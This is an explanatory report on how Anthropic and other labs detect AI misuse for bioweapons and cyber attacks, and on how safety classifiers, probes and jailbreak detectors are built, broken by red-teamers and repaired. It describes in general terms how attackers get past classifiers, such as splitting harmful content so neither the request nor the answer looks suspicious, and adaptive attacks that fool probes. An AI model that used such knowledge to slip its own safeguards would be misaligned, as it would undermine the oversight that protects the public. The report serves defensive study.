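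A single message shows what someone wants to know, but the rest of the account may show who they work for, what equipment they have, what they have already tried and whom they are trying to avoid. Anthropic had difficulty judging individual messages from a Russian procurement operation for military customers, because each request for a price or a supplier looked ordinary.

But account histories can be misleading too. The orthopoxvirus account belonged to a reseller, so its history mixed questions from more than a dozen people. An automated system that treated them as one customer could see an alarming combination of interests that no single person had, and a ban would cut off all of the customers for what one of them had done. One person can also spread a project over several accounts so that none of them looks unusual. Investigators therefore have to work out which accounts belong to the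 same person and which messages within an account come from different people.

Anthropic searched 30 days of traffic associated with the institutions of states it considers adversarial to see how much of this activity there was. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the total is not a count of misuse. Some had notable dual-use potential, though Anthropic didn't say how many. Because Anthropic chose the institutions in advance, the 35 efforts are not a representative sample of all biological research on Claude. The search would also have missed scientists Anthropic couldn't link to an institution.

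### Why intent stayed unproven

Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names and countries partly for that reason. Their projects had plausible medical or scientific uses, and none of them told Claude they wanted a weapon.

Anthropic argues that the absence of a stated harmful purpose is weak evidence of innocence, because a sophisticated actor would avoid stating one. The scientists involved may not know the purpose themselves. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, who became one of its leaders and later defected to the United States, described scientists who learned the truth only after a promotion.

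The history is relevant, but it is risky for a company to rely too heavily on this argument. If an open threat is suspicious and a harmless explanation is what a clever attacker would offer, nothing a virologist writes can clear them. The signs of concealment are also ambiguous, because anyone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude, whether they are studying a virus or writing a school essay. The vague progress reports and the change of emphasis in the chikungunya drafts are more specific to the research, but a scientist with a legitimate project might also write cautiously to avoid being refused.

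Anthropic banned the accounts in both toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, so it didn't have to prove anything about weapons. It couldn't ban a scientist doing the same work in a supported country for that reason, and would have to judge the research itself.

Some news coverage left out this uncertainty. The Washington Examiner reported in *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons, which is more than Anthropic claimed. The Free Press Journal's headline, *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*, is equally firm, but the article explains that Anthropic found no concrete instance of an outright malicious attempt.

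CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* makes a different error. It reported that the five cases provide evidence of capability but can't show that anyone would use that capability to develop a weapon. Anthropic had written this about laboratory evaluations. It published the cases because they provide evidence that evaluations can't of what real scientists try to do with a model. Anthropic concluded that states of concern are running significant dual-use projects whose researchers routinely evade its access controls, but it did not conclude that a biological threat assisted by Claude was imminent.

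### Scoring accounts by risk

Investigators can't study every suspicious account in depth, so they have to choose which to look at first. Anthropic has developed a method for ranking accounts, though for cyber misuse rather than weapons misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the method, called the AI Risk Enablement Score, which rates an account from 0 to 100 based on how threatening the person appears to be, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and how much damage they did or could do.

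Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because they want an account to stay visible when one factor is absent or unclear. Suppose an investigator rates each factor from 0 to 1 and gives a case 0 for intent, because nobody can establish any, 0.6 for the model's contribution and 0.9 for potential damage. Multiplying gives 0, while an average with equal weights gives 0.5, or 50 out of 100.

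This approach would suit the biological cases, where the missing factor is nearly always intent. But many legitimate virologists get a lot of help from a model with work on dangerous viruses, so they could reach the same score of 50 without having done anything wrong. The published analysis can't show how often this would happen, because it covers 832 accounts, all of which Anthropic had already banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It shows how the score ranks known offenders, but not how well it separates them from other users.

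Within that group, some of the usual signs of risk were poor predictors. The correlation between a person's technical skill and the rest of their score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of attack techniques a person used was also a poor predictor. One espionage group used 30 techniques and scored the maximum of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The espionage group stood out because it had set up Claude to carry out most of an attack by itself.

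The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of that increase may come from better detection. Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to detect the behaviour associated with high scores.

### Traffic that investigators can't read

All of these methods need data to examine, and zero data retention removes most of it. A real-time classifier can still block a message, but nobody can later check what the same customer asked the week before. Businesses have good reasons to want zero retention, since their prompts may contain legal advice, drug-safety reports or other confidential material.

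In June 2026, Anthropic tried to close this gap for its most capable models by keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those that came through other companies' platforms. Forrester warned businesses in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that the new rule overrode any existing zero-retention agreements. Less than three months later, after customers had objected, Anthropic dropped the requirement, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring zero-retention customers, called Private Safety Processing, the month before.

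Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement. Automated systems examine a moving window of recent traffic for attempts to develop biological or offensive cyber capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. The flags go to the customer's staff, and no one at Anthropic reviews them.

This should work well for a bank with a stolen API key, because the bank wants to catch the thief and knows its own employees. It would work badly if the customer were the offender. An operator like the one behind the chikungunya platform would receive the warnings about its own scientists and could use them to learn what Anthropic's systems detect. Even honest customers see only their own flags, whereas Anthropic's investigators solved their cases by linking accounts that appeared unrelated. Anthropic's September threat report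 lists "the rudimentary observability provided by data retention" among the requirements for offering advanced biological help safely.

Stored transcripts can let a company look for misuse that its monitoring missed, as Anthropic did on its feedback platforms. The setting that switched off the biological classifiers there had also stopped the logging of flags, so reviewers never received any. But the transcripts still existed, so when the company discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent, The Next Web reports. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from other red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

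Nobody could have carried out this check under zero data retention. But the reviewers read only transcripts that the model had flagged, so the check can't show how many harmful conversations the model missed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) writes that if someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, there would be a good chance that they had found traffic the classifiers didn't cover, rather than a jailbreak that defeated them.

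### What OpenAI and Google have published

OpenAI and Google also publish information about misuse of their models. Anthropic credits OpenAI with calling attention to illicit distillation since early 2025, and Google with a threat tracker on it in 2026. But Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had ever published evidence of potential misuse of its own platform for biological weapons. If that is right, neither OpenAI's nor Google's misuse reports had described a biological case before September 2026.

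That is a company's hedged statement about its competitors. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* likewise called the report the first public account of its kind by an AI firm. Anthropic's claim doesn't cover conventional weapons, so it doesn't establish what the other two companies have disclosed about those.

OpenAI and Google may have had no such cases, failed to detect them, or investigated them in private. Companies largely choose whether to publish. In *Anthropic report*, a commentary on the five cases, the physician Gounder (2026) stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that no legal guardrails protect against this kind of use. The lack of published cases from other companies is therefore poor evidence that the misuse happens only on Claude. The chikungunya platform was built to pass refused questions to a competitor's model,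 so at least one other company probably had traffic worth investigating.

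## How is a classifier changed after red teams break it?

A company usually has to change the classifier to close a weakness for every user at once. Engineers change what the classifier learns from, or how it works, rather than adding the successful attack to a list of forbidden phrases, because the next attacker would word it differently. Anthropic calls its method Constitutional Classifiers because it starts from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to block and what to allow.

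### From written rules to a blocked answer

Sharma and colleagues published the constitution of a classifier for chemical weapons. The constitution forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals, for example, and permits explanations of school chemistry or common medicines. It also permits harmful requests on other subjects, such as building a gun or making a bomb, because this classifier covers only chemical weapons. Other safeguards have to catch those requests.

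Engineers give the rules to a language model that has had no refusal training. The model writes requests in every category and then answers them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Engineers therefore don't have to collect thousands of real conversations about weapons, and they can generate new training examples as soon as they change a rule.

The next step is augmentation, in which software translates the examples, paraphrases them and combines them with known jailbreaks so that the same meaning appears in many forms. Sharma and colleagues found that more varied rewriting generally made the classifiers more robust. They also mixed in ordinary harmless conversations obtained from contractors rather than customers.

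They then trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the labelled examples. As the model wrote, the output classifier estimated the probability that the whole answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer when the estimate passed a threshold. The system can stop an answer after the dangerous part has already appeared, but this happened in only 1.17% of about 10,000 attacks in a test.

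The engineers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that blocked the most attacks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed false positives on at most 5% of the single requests in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the finished classifiers cut the success rate of synthetic attacks kept out of training from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

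### Where a finding enters

The right repair depends on why the classifier missed the attack. If the rules don't cover the subject, or cover it ambiguously, the engineers need a new rule. If the rules are clear but the classifier didn't recognise the subject in an unfamiliar form, the engineers need new examples in that form. A model can write these as variations on the attack.

Sometimes the classifier scores an attack just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold is then the quickest fix because it needs no retraining, but it also blocks harmless exchanges on every subject the classifier covers. Finally, the classifier may lack information it needs to recognise the attack, and then only a new architecture will help. Anthropic expected such redesigns to take weeks or months.

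More training data doesn't always improve a classifier. Sharma and colleagues had a language model invent new attacks for their first classifiers, which helped. They left this material out of the chemical weapons classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden ones. They also warn that training on poor-quality attacks can make a classifier worse.

The permitted rules matter for security as well as convenience. When the researchers removed the harmless examples generated from those rules, the classifiers became much worse at stopping attacks. A classifier that can't recognise harmless chemistry gives it high scores, so the engineers have to raise the threshold to keep false positives down, and more attacks then get through.

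Anthropic's 2024 prototype had a 44% refusal rate. Anthropic then made several improvements, including better rules for what is permitted. A later version for the same subject had a false positive rate of about 1.74% and let fewer of the recorded attacks through, although no red-teamer had yet tried to break that version specifically.

### A rule split in two

Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot for readers of crime novels, with a classifier that should stop it from revealing the murderer. The classifier's constitution forbids naming the murderer but permits help with school essays. A tester asks for an essay on how the author hides the murderer's motive, and the chatbot names the murderer in the essay. The classifier lets the answer through because its training examples included many essays, all labelled harmless.

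The engineers replace the essay rule in the constitution with two narrower ones, one permitting essays that don't name the culprit and one forbidding essays that do, even for school. A language model writes a thousand examples under each rule, in pairs that share the same novel and the same assignment. Only one essay in each pair names the culprit. Without the pairing, the classifier might learn to block essays in general.

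The engineers test both versions on 200 new essays, 100 of which name the culprit. The old classifier blocks 20 of the 100 spoilers and one of the 100 harmless essays. The new one blocks 94 spoilers but also 15 harmless essays, most of which are about the detective. In the training examples, essays that discussed one character at length were nearly always about the murderer.

To reduce the 15 false positives, the engineers add a permitted category for essays about the detective and train the classifier again. It now blocks 93 spoilers and three harmless essays. Raising the threshold might also have reduced the false positives to three, but it might have let another 30 spoilers through.

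Sharma and colleagues report that they reduced false positives in early experiments by retraining with new permitted categories for content that the previous classifier had wrongly blocked.

Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, has automated much of the process. Its classifier screens for general harms, such as help with gambling, and the public account doesn't cover weapons. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff confirm a new problem and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write roughly 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new category of harm, every harmless example is on the same subject as the harmful ones, as in the bookshop's pairs.

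The system also identifies the mistakes the current classifier makes on the new material. A classifier that hasn't been trained on a subject tends to either block or allow nearly everything, so the system adjusts the training examples to correct for this. When Ming and colleagues reversed the adjustment, the retrained classifier performed worse.

Sangfor also searches for subjects its rules have missed. Software measures how much each live conversation differs in meaning from the nearest training examples, and groups the ones that differ most. If a group reaches 30 conversations, staff decide whether it is a new kind of harm or a harmless new topic. The company says the system dealt with 14 of 15 new problems in two months without an engineer taking over. But rare weapons requests might never form a group of 30, so this method seems better suited to common abuses.

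### When the classifier sees only half the exchange

After the 2025 classifiers, Anthropic's red-teamers found attacks that better examples alone were unlikely to stop. The input classifier checked only the request and the output classifier checked only the answer, so the attackers made each look harmless by itself.

These attacks made the model less useful to very different degrees. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of very hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, while another lowered it only to 49%. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the January 2026 paper on the successor system, concludes that attackers could probably find versions that do less damage to the answers.

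Anthropic's fix was an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request. It first checks the request alone, then the answer in batches as the model writes it. The engineers didn't need a special training method. They took the kind of classifier they already used for requests and gave it the whole exchange as input.

Anthropic compared the systems by counting high-risk attacks, meaning those that answered more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older system and two in 226,000 on the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by about half. Four of the 13 answered all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to develop, by the red-teamers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier answered all eight, and it took 100 hours.

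But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced, because it used a larger model to check the answers.

### Making the repair affordable

Most exchanges have nothing to do with weapons, so Anthropic added a classifier that uses less compute to screen exchanges first. The second, more accurate classifier checks only what the first one flags. The first classifier can therefore be overcautious without annoying users, because a false alarm leads to another check instead of a refusal.

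The first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If checking everything with the second classifier takes 100 units of compute, this two-stage cascade takes about 33 for the first stage and 10 for the second, or 43 in total. The cascade, a newer and more efficient model, and other technical improvements together reduced compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier. The newer model alone accounted for a threefold reduction.

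The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of the remaining computation, so Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe. While a model writes, it calculates a large set of internal numbers for each word fragment. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange seems. The model has to calculate the numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per word fragment, while a small separate classifier needs about eight billion.

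A single word fragment can score high by accident. To keep a short spike from getting a harmless answer flagged, the engineers averaged the scores over 16 consecutive fragments during training.

Another problem is that the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer may open with the same harmless paragraph as an innocent one. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that paragraph low in the harmful answer, and push it towards an uncertain score for both. Anthropic's training method instead gives the most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. Each position's weight is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. If three positions in a harmful answer score –4, –4 and 4, the last one gets more than 99.9% of the weight, so the harmless opening hardly counts.

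The probe also made different mistakes from the separate classifier, so the two worked better together than either did alone. In the final system, the probe screens everything and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic. The second stage then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a mildly suspicious score of 1, while the classifier gives it –3, which strongly indicates that it is harmless. The final score is 0.55 – 1.35 = –0.8, so the exchange goes through if the threshold is zero.

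The first stage uses almost no compute, so the total depends mainly on the 5.5% of traffic that reaches the second stage. This is why the probe cut the cascade's compute use to about an eighth. The whole system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

### What 1,736 hours of attacks found

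Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to develop. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model. The table compares the four systems, with the older one's compute use set at 100.

| System | Relative cost | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Attacks per 100,000 attempts |
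| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The saving is beyond doubt, but the evidence on robustness is weaker than the rates make it look. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce three or four high-risk attacks on average, but one or none about 12% of the time if the attempts were independent. The three newer systems together had eight in nearly a million attempts, when the old rate would have given 18 or 19. That difference is much harder to attribute to chance, so the improvement over the older design is probably real. But one attack is far too few to show that the final version is more robust than the two before it.

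The tests also differed in ways that could have affected the results. The systems guarded different Claude models. When testing the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with their marking schemes. The extra help and money should have made attacks more likely to succeed, so if anything they strengthen the evidence for the newer systems.

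No bounty participant found an attack on the two-stage cascade that drew answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The paper doesn't mention any such jailbreak of the final system, or say whether the same experts tried to find one. Few successful attacks in a bounty therefore can't rule out a universal jailbreak by a better-equipped team.

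### Checks before release

Red-teaming every small change for months would be too slow, so engineers first run automated tests. Anthropic published its test results for the classifiers it was preparing to release in May 2025.

Coverage tests measure whether a classifier recognises the subjects it should. The candidate classifier blocked every question from Anthropic's internal trial about planning a biological attack, or blocked the answer. It blocked only 64.6% of a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge and 72.3% of a virology test. Anthropic hadn't aimed for 100% on those two sets, because they exclude the most dangerous questions. A perfect score could even have meant that the classifier was blocking ordinary virology.

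To test robustness, Anthropic disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreaks, producing about 10,000 attacks. The candidate classifier blocked 99.7% of them. This is weaker evidence of robustness than 10,000 varied attacks would provide, because the attacks all came from the same 25 questions and used methods Anthropic already knew.

The company also replayed old attacks from its bug bounty, using only those that had obtained at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. The earlier system blocked 93.1% of them and the candidate blocked 98.3%. This is encouraging for a smaller classifier, but the attackers were trying to beat an earlier one, and someone attacking the new one would adapt to it.

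An average score can also hide a new weakness. If a candidate classifier stops 99% of most kinds of attack but has become worse at stopping one rare kind, its overall score may still improve. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend regression tests, which compare the candidate with the previous version on each kind of attack separately.

None of these test sets closely resembles what millions of users write, so Anthropic also tried the 2026 system in a shadow deployment. A classifier in shadow deployment judges live traffic, and engineers record its decisions without letting them affect users. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the system ran on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and flagged 0.05% of it, compared with 0.073% for Anthropic's own version of the older system. (Anthropic's announcement claims a much larger drop, from 0.38%, but that figure came from a different test.)

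Shadow deployment shows false positives and running costs well, but it shows much less about missed attacks because nobody knows how many attacks the traffic contained. Anthropic still needs human red-teamers to find those, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that teams who rely on synthetic tests alone can end up with a classifier that does well only on those tests. The paper also recommends testing the complete product to catch software errors like the one in the 2024 exercise.

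### What OpenAI and Google have published

OpenAI also uses a two-stage system, but its first stage screens for a subject, while Anthropic's screens for signs of an attack. For ChatGPT agent, a fast classifier picked out exchanges about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether they concerned weapons. VentureBeat reported that the first stage caught 96% of the biology-related content in tests and the second caught 84% of the weapons-related content. If the second figure holds for everything the first stage passes on, the two together would catch about 81% of weapons-related content. Account bans and the model's refusals provide further protection.

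A filter that selects by subject sends nearly all of a virologist's work to the second stage, which makes it more expensive for that kind of user. But to avoid the second stage, an attacker has to hide the subject completely, not just make the request look innocent.

OpenAI may since have added a component similar to Anthropic's probes. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, says the system card for GPT-5.6 describes classifiers that read the model's internal state. When they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. NeuralTrust also says OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

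Of the two, Google DeepMind has published more technical detail, but it concerns cyber attacks rather than weapons. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short requests often failed on long ones. One reason is that the probes averaged scores across the text. If a document has 10,000 word fragments and only 50 are harmful, the average barely changes. The researchers designed a probe that uses the highest scores instead, which worked better on long documents.

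Google's two-stage design sets two thresholds on the probe's score. It allows requests that score low, acts on those that score high, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to a language model. In one test, the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini against cyber misuse.

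Anthropic and Google differ on how much protection a probe gives against a determined attacker. Anthropic says a model's internal state is much harder to manipulate than its answers. Kramár and colleagues at Google report that their techniques did little to stop adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps adjusting to the defence. When Anthropic tested its probe by itself, it used only recorded attacks by people who had not been trying to fool a probe. When people attacked the live system, the probe was working alongside a separate classifier, so the good result may be largely due to the combination. Google's finding is a reason for caution about any system that relies on a probe to decide which exchanges a stronger classifier checks, because an attack that fools the probe never reaches that classifier.

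## Do updated classifiers stop later attacks?

Engineers can easily check that a retrained classifier blocks the attack that prompted the repair. Testing it against future attacks is harder because nobody has written them yet. Researchers therefore hold some attacks back from training and use them as stand-ins for future ones. Three experiments have done this, and in each the updated defence stopped far more of the held-back attacks than the original did. How well these results predict performance against real attackers depends on how new the held-back attacks were.

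### One jailbreak, a thousand variations

The method comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). The researchers doubted that anyone could build a defence that resists every jailbreak. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release. The researchers proposed that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and learn to block a whole class of them after seeing a handful of examples.

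A handful of jailbreaks is too few to train on, because a classifier trained repeatedly on the same few prompts may learn only their wording. The researchers therefore used a language model to generate variations. Given one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request, the model summarised the jailbreak's strategy and wrote a new prompt that applied it to the new request. They repeated this 1,000 times for each strategy. The variations change the subject but keep the strategy, so the classifier should learn to recognise the strategy. The method worked even though many of the variations didn't follow the original faithfully.

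To test it, the researchers built a benchmark from six published jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, they prepared three sets of attacks, with no harmful request appearing in more than one set. The first set supplied the observed examples, the second used the same strategy on new requests, and the third used a modified version of the strategy to imitate an attacker who adjusts a jailbreak after a developer blocks it. The requests covered harm in general, from identity theft to bombs.

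Peng and colleagues compared five defences on three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. All five used the multiplied examples:

- retraining a classifier that checks the user's request
- showing that classifier the five most similar known attacks each time it judges a request
- training a much simpler statistical model on numerical summaries of the prompts
- having a language model write text patterns that match the attacks
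- adding a short text to the user's prompt that steers the model away from harmful answers

Retraining the classifier worked best. After the researchers had observed one example of each jailbreak strategy, retraining cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on those strategies and by 93.6% on modified versions of them. These reductions are relative. If half of the attacks in each group had worked before the update, 0.2% of the familiar ones and 3.2% of the modified ones would work after it, so a modified jailbreak would be 16 times as likely to succeed as a familiar one.

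The text patterns also did well on familiar strategies but lost much more of their effect on the modified ones, as one would expect from a defence that matches wording.

Generating variations of the observed examples made a large difference. When the researchers trained the classifier on unaltered copies of the examples, 12% of the attacks in the two test sets combined still succeeded. With 1,000 attempted variations per strategy, about 1.3% did. The quality of the language model that wrote the variations mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest lowered the attack success rate by roughly 40%, and some of the steps in between made no improvement.

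All five defences refused more harmless requests than before, and the retrained classifier had one of the smallest increases. The researchers measured this on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The design favoured a good result, because they had used harmless WildChat examples in training and then set the classifier's threshold so that the system refused about as often as it had before. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have done well on WildChat partly because it was trained on examples from it. WildChat is a general collection and probably contains few advanced questions about viruses or toxins, so it is also a poor test of how a weapons classifier would affect the users it is most likely to block by mistake.

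In the benchmark, the defender also starts with successful attacks that someone has already identified, whereas a company first has to notice them in its traffic.

### Training on the first half of a red-team exercise

Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report describes a test of the same method on weapons questions. The company took about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 exercise that Sharma and colleagues had described and split them into an earlier and a later half. Engineers generated variations of the attacks in the earlier half and trained a classifier on the results. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% before the update to 0.53% after it.

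These attacks are more realistic than the benchmark's in one respect, because people wrote them while competing for money and changed their approach over two months as they learned what failed. But the later half was probably easier to recognise than attacks by new people would be, because participants sought the same ten answers throughout and many of them probably contributed to both halves. The classifier may have learned to recognise the questions as well as the methods used to disguise them.

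The update also made the classifier worse for biologists. It wrongly blocked 21.5% of the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, up from 17.9% before the update. Anthropic thought the classifier had probably started to block biology in general, and believed that more harmless examples of advanced biology would correct this.

That is plausible, since Sharma and colleagues had reduced false positives in a similar way. But it leaves the main result harder to interpret, because a classifier can stop more attacks by flagging more material on the whole subject, and the published figures don't separate this effect from better recognition of attacks. An increase of 3.6 percentage points seems too small to explain a twentyfold drop by itself. Still, a fair comparison would use two classifiers with the same false positive rate, and Anthropic's account of the test, which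 is only a few lines long, doesn't include one.

### Ten months of public jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, did compare detectors at the same false positive rate, and over a much longer period. They wanted to measure distribution shift, where the data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. This can make a detector worse even if the detector itself hasn't changed.

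The researchers collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. Privacy rules kept them from using a company's traffic, so they partly simulated it. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of a website where users shared and voted on jailbreaks. For each day, they drew ten, favouring either the most popular, as a novice might, or those gaining votes fastest, as an enthusiast might. They attached a different harmful request to each. Another 900 or so jailbreaks came from online forums and similar sites, and the harmless prompts came from WildChat.

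Researchers trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. They compared it with two detectors that they retrained every week, one on labels from people and one on its own labels. They set all three to flag one harmless prompt in 1,000. Over the whole period, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, while the retrained detectors each caught 99.7%.

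The detector that labelled its own training data did as well as the one with human help. Each week, the current detector labelled all the new prompts. The researchers treated those labels as correct, added the labelled prompts to the earlier data, and trained the next detector on the combined set.

Training a detector on its own labels can work when jailbreaks change slowly, although it can't add attacks that the detector has no way of recognising. If someone gives a popular jailbreak a new opening, the detector still recognises the rest of the text and labels the prompt as an attack. The next version is trained on that label and learns that the new opening is suspicious too. When someone else replaces the ending a month later, the updated detector recognises the jailbreak by its opening. After enough small changes, the text may have nothing in common with the original, but the latest detector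 still recognises it.

### When self-labelling breaks down

If a jailbreak changes too much in one step, the detector labels it harmless, and the next round of training reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues tried to find out when this happens.

Retraining the detector on its own labels no longer helped when the researchers labelled only the first week of data by hand. With one false positive in 100 allowed, the detector they never retrained caught 98.0% of jailbreaks. Retrained on its own labels, it caught 97.5% with weekly updates, 96.7% with monthly ones and 96.3% with one every two months. Retraining on human labels kept it at 99.7% or more at every interval. The researchers ran these variations only once, and the fixed detector's score had a margin of error of two percentage points in their main experiment, so self-labelling may not have made the detector worse.

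Another experiment aimed to save computation by retraining the detector on only the half of the prompts where its confidence was lowest. These prompts should be the most informative, but they are also the most likely to have been labelled wrongly by the detector. Detection fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, about the same as for a detector that is never updated.

The weekly detector did worst on new kinds of attack. The researchers tested it with two automated jailbreak methods that weren't in their collection. Among the attacks that got a harmful answer, it caught 10% from one method and 14% from the other. If such attacks had arrived in its traffic, it would have added most of them to its training data as harmless prompts.

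For this situation, the researchers built a monitor that tests what a prompt does, regardless of how it looks. It combines a suspicious prompt with other requests that a model should refuse, and checks whether the model answers them. It caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. It was less accurate than the weekly detector on ordinary jailbreaks, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could then add correctly labelled examples to the training data. This is a good argument for offline monitoring, because a company can't generate variants of an attack it hasn't noticed.

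### Is a later attack a new attack?

The table shows what each experiment held back and how the updated defence did on it.

| Experiment | Held-back attacks | Attacks that got through | Effect on harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | Modified versions of six known strategies | Down by 93.6% | Small rise in refusals of ordinary requests |
| Anthropic | Second half of a red-team exercise | 11% before, 0.53% after | False positives on hard biology questions up from 17.9% to 21.5% |
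| Piet and colleagues | Nine months of later jailbreaks | 4.2% with a fixed detector, 0.3% with weekly updates | Same false positive rate for both, 0.1% |

Nobody attacked the updated defence in any of these experiments. The red-teamers who wrote the second half of Anthropic's prompts were still attacking the original system, so they had no reason to avoid what the new classifier had learned to detect. Piet and colleagues say they assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector or doesn't try to get around it. In real use, people whose jailbreak stops working will notice at once, and some will keep changing it until it works again.

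A date split is therefore a reasonable test of a classifier against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet and give up when the jailbreaks fail. These were the attackers Anthropic was most worried about. The split is a much weaker test against the skilled people who write the jailbreaks.

Later attacks can also pair old jailbreaks with new harmful requests. Piet and colleagues got most of their jailbreaks from one website, but only 76 of these were distinct, so each appeared about 40 times on average, with a new harmful request attached. Most of the change from month to month was in which jailbreaks were popular.

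Research on computer networks shows how much this distinction can matter. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) evaluates programs that detect hostile network traffic. When three of these programs trained on the earliest 70% of each family of attacks, they caught between 96.2% and 99.8% of the later attacks from the same families. When the researchers left a whole family out of training, average detection of that family fell to 69.6% for the best program and 18.2% for the worst. Network traffic is very different from language, so the exact figures don't carry over, but the results suggest that a classifier can do well on a test that splits attacks by date and still miss many attacks from new families.

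Results from Sangfor's classifier for language models in commercial use support the same conclusion. Ming and colleagues scored each version on six threats that the company dealt with one after another. The score runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed attacks and false positives. On the sixth threat, the original classifier scored 58. Five updates aimed at the other threats raised the score to only 69, and the update aimed at the sixth raised it to 97. On the fourth threat, the score rose from 52 to 60 after three updates aimed at earlier threats, then to 99 after the update aimed at the fourth.

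The repairs lasted because Sangfor trains each version from scratch on the examples it has kept from every earlier round. The classifier scored 97 on the first threat after the update for that threat, and 96 after five more updates. The final version also scored between 92 and 97 on other researchers' published attacks that used three of the same techniques, so it had learned more than patterns specific to Sangfor's own customers. But updating for one threat gave only modest protection against the next.

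Anthropic is more optimistic that a repair will help against other attacks, because Sharma and colleagues found that training against one category of jailbreak can protect against others the classifier wasn't trained on. The two findings may be compatible, since Sangfor's classifier is a small model and three of its six threats were new subjects, such as gambling, on which training with disguised requests would hardly help. However, the sixth threat was a new disguise, and the five earlier updates still closed less than half of the gap. Protection may carry over to closely related attacks, but a company shouldn't count on it for unfamiliar ones.

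### Attackers who study the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who tailored their approach to each one. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of these defences, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. On a selection of the tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while participants in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

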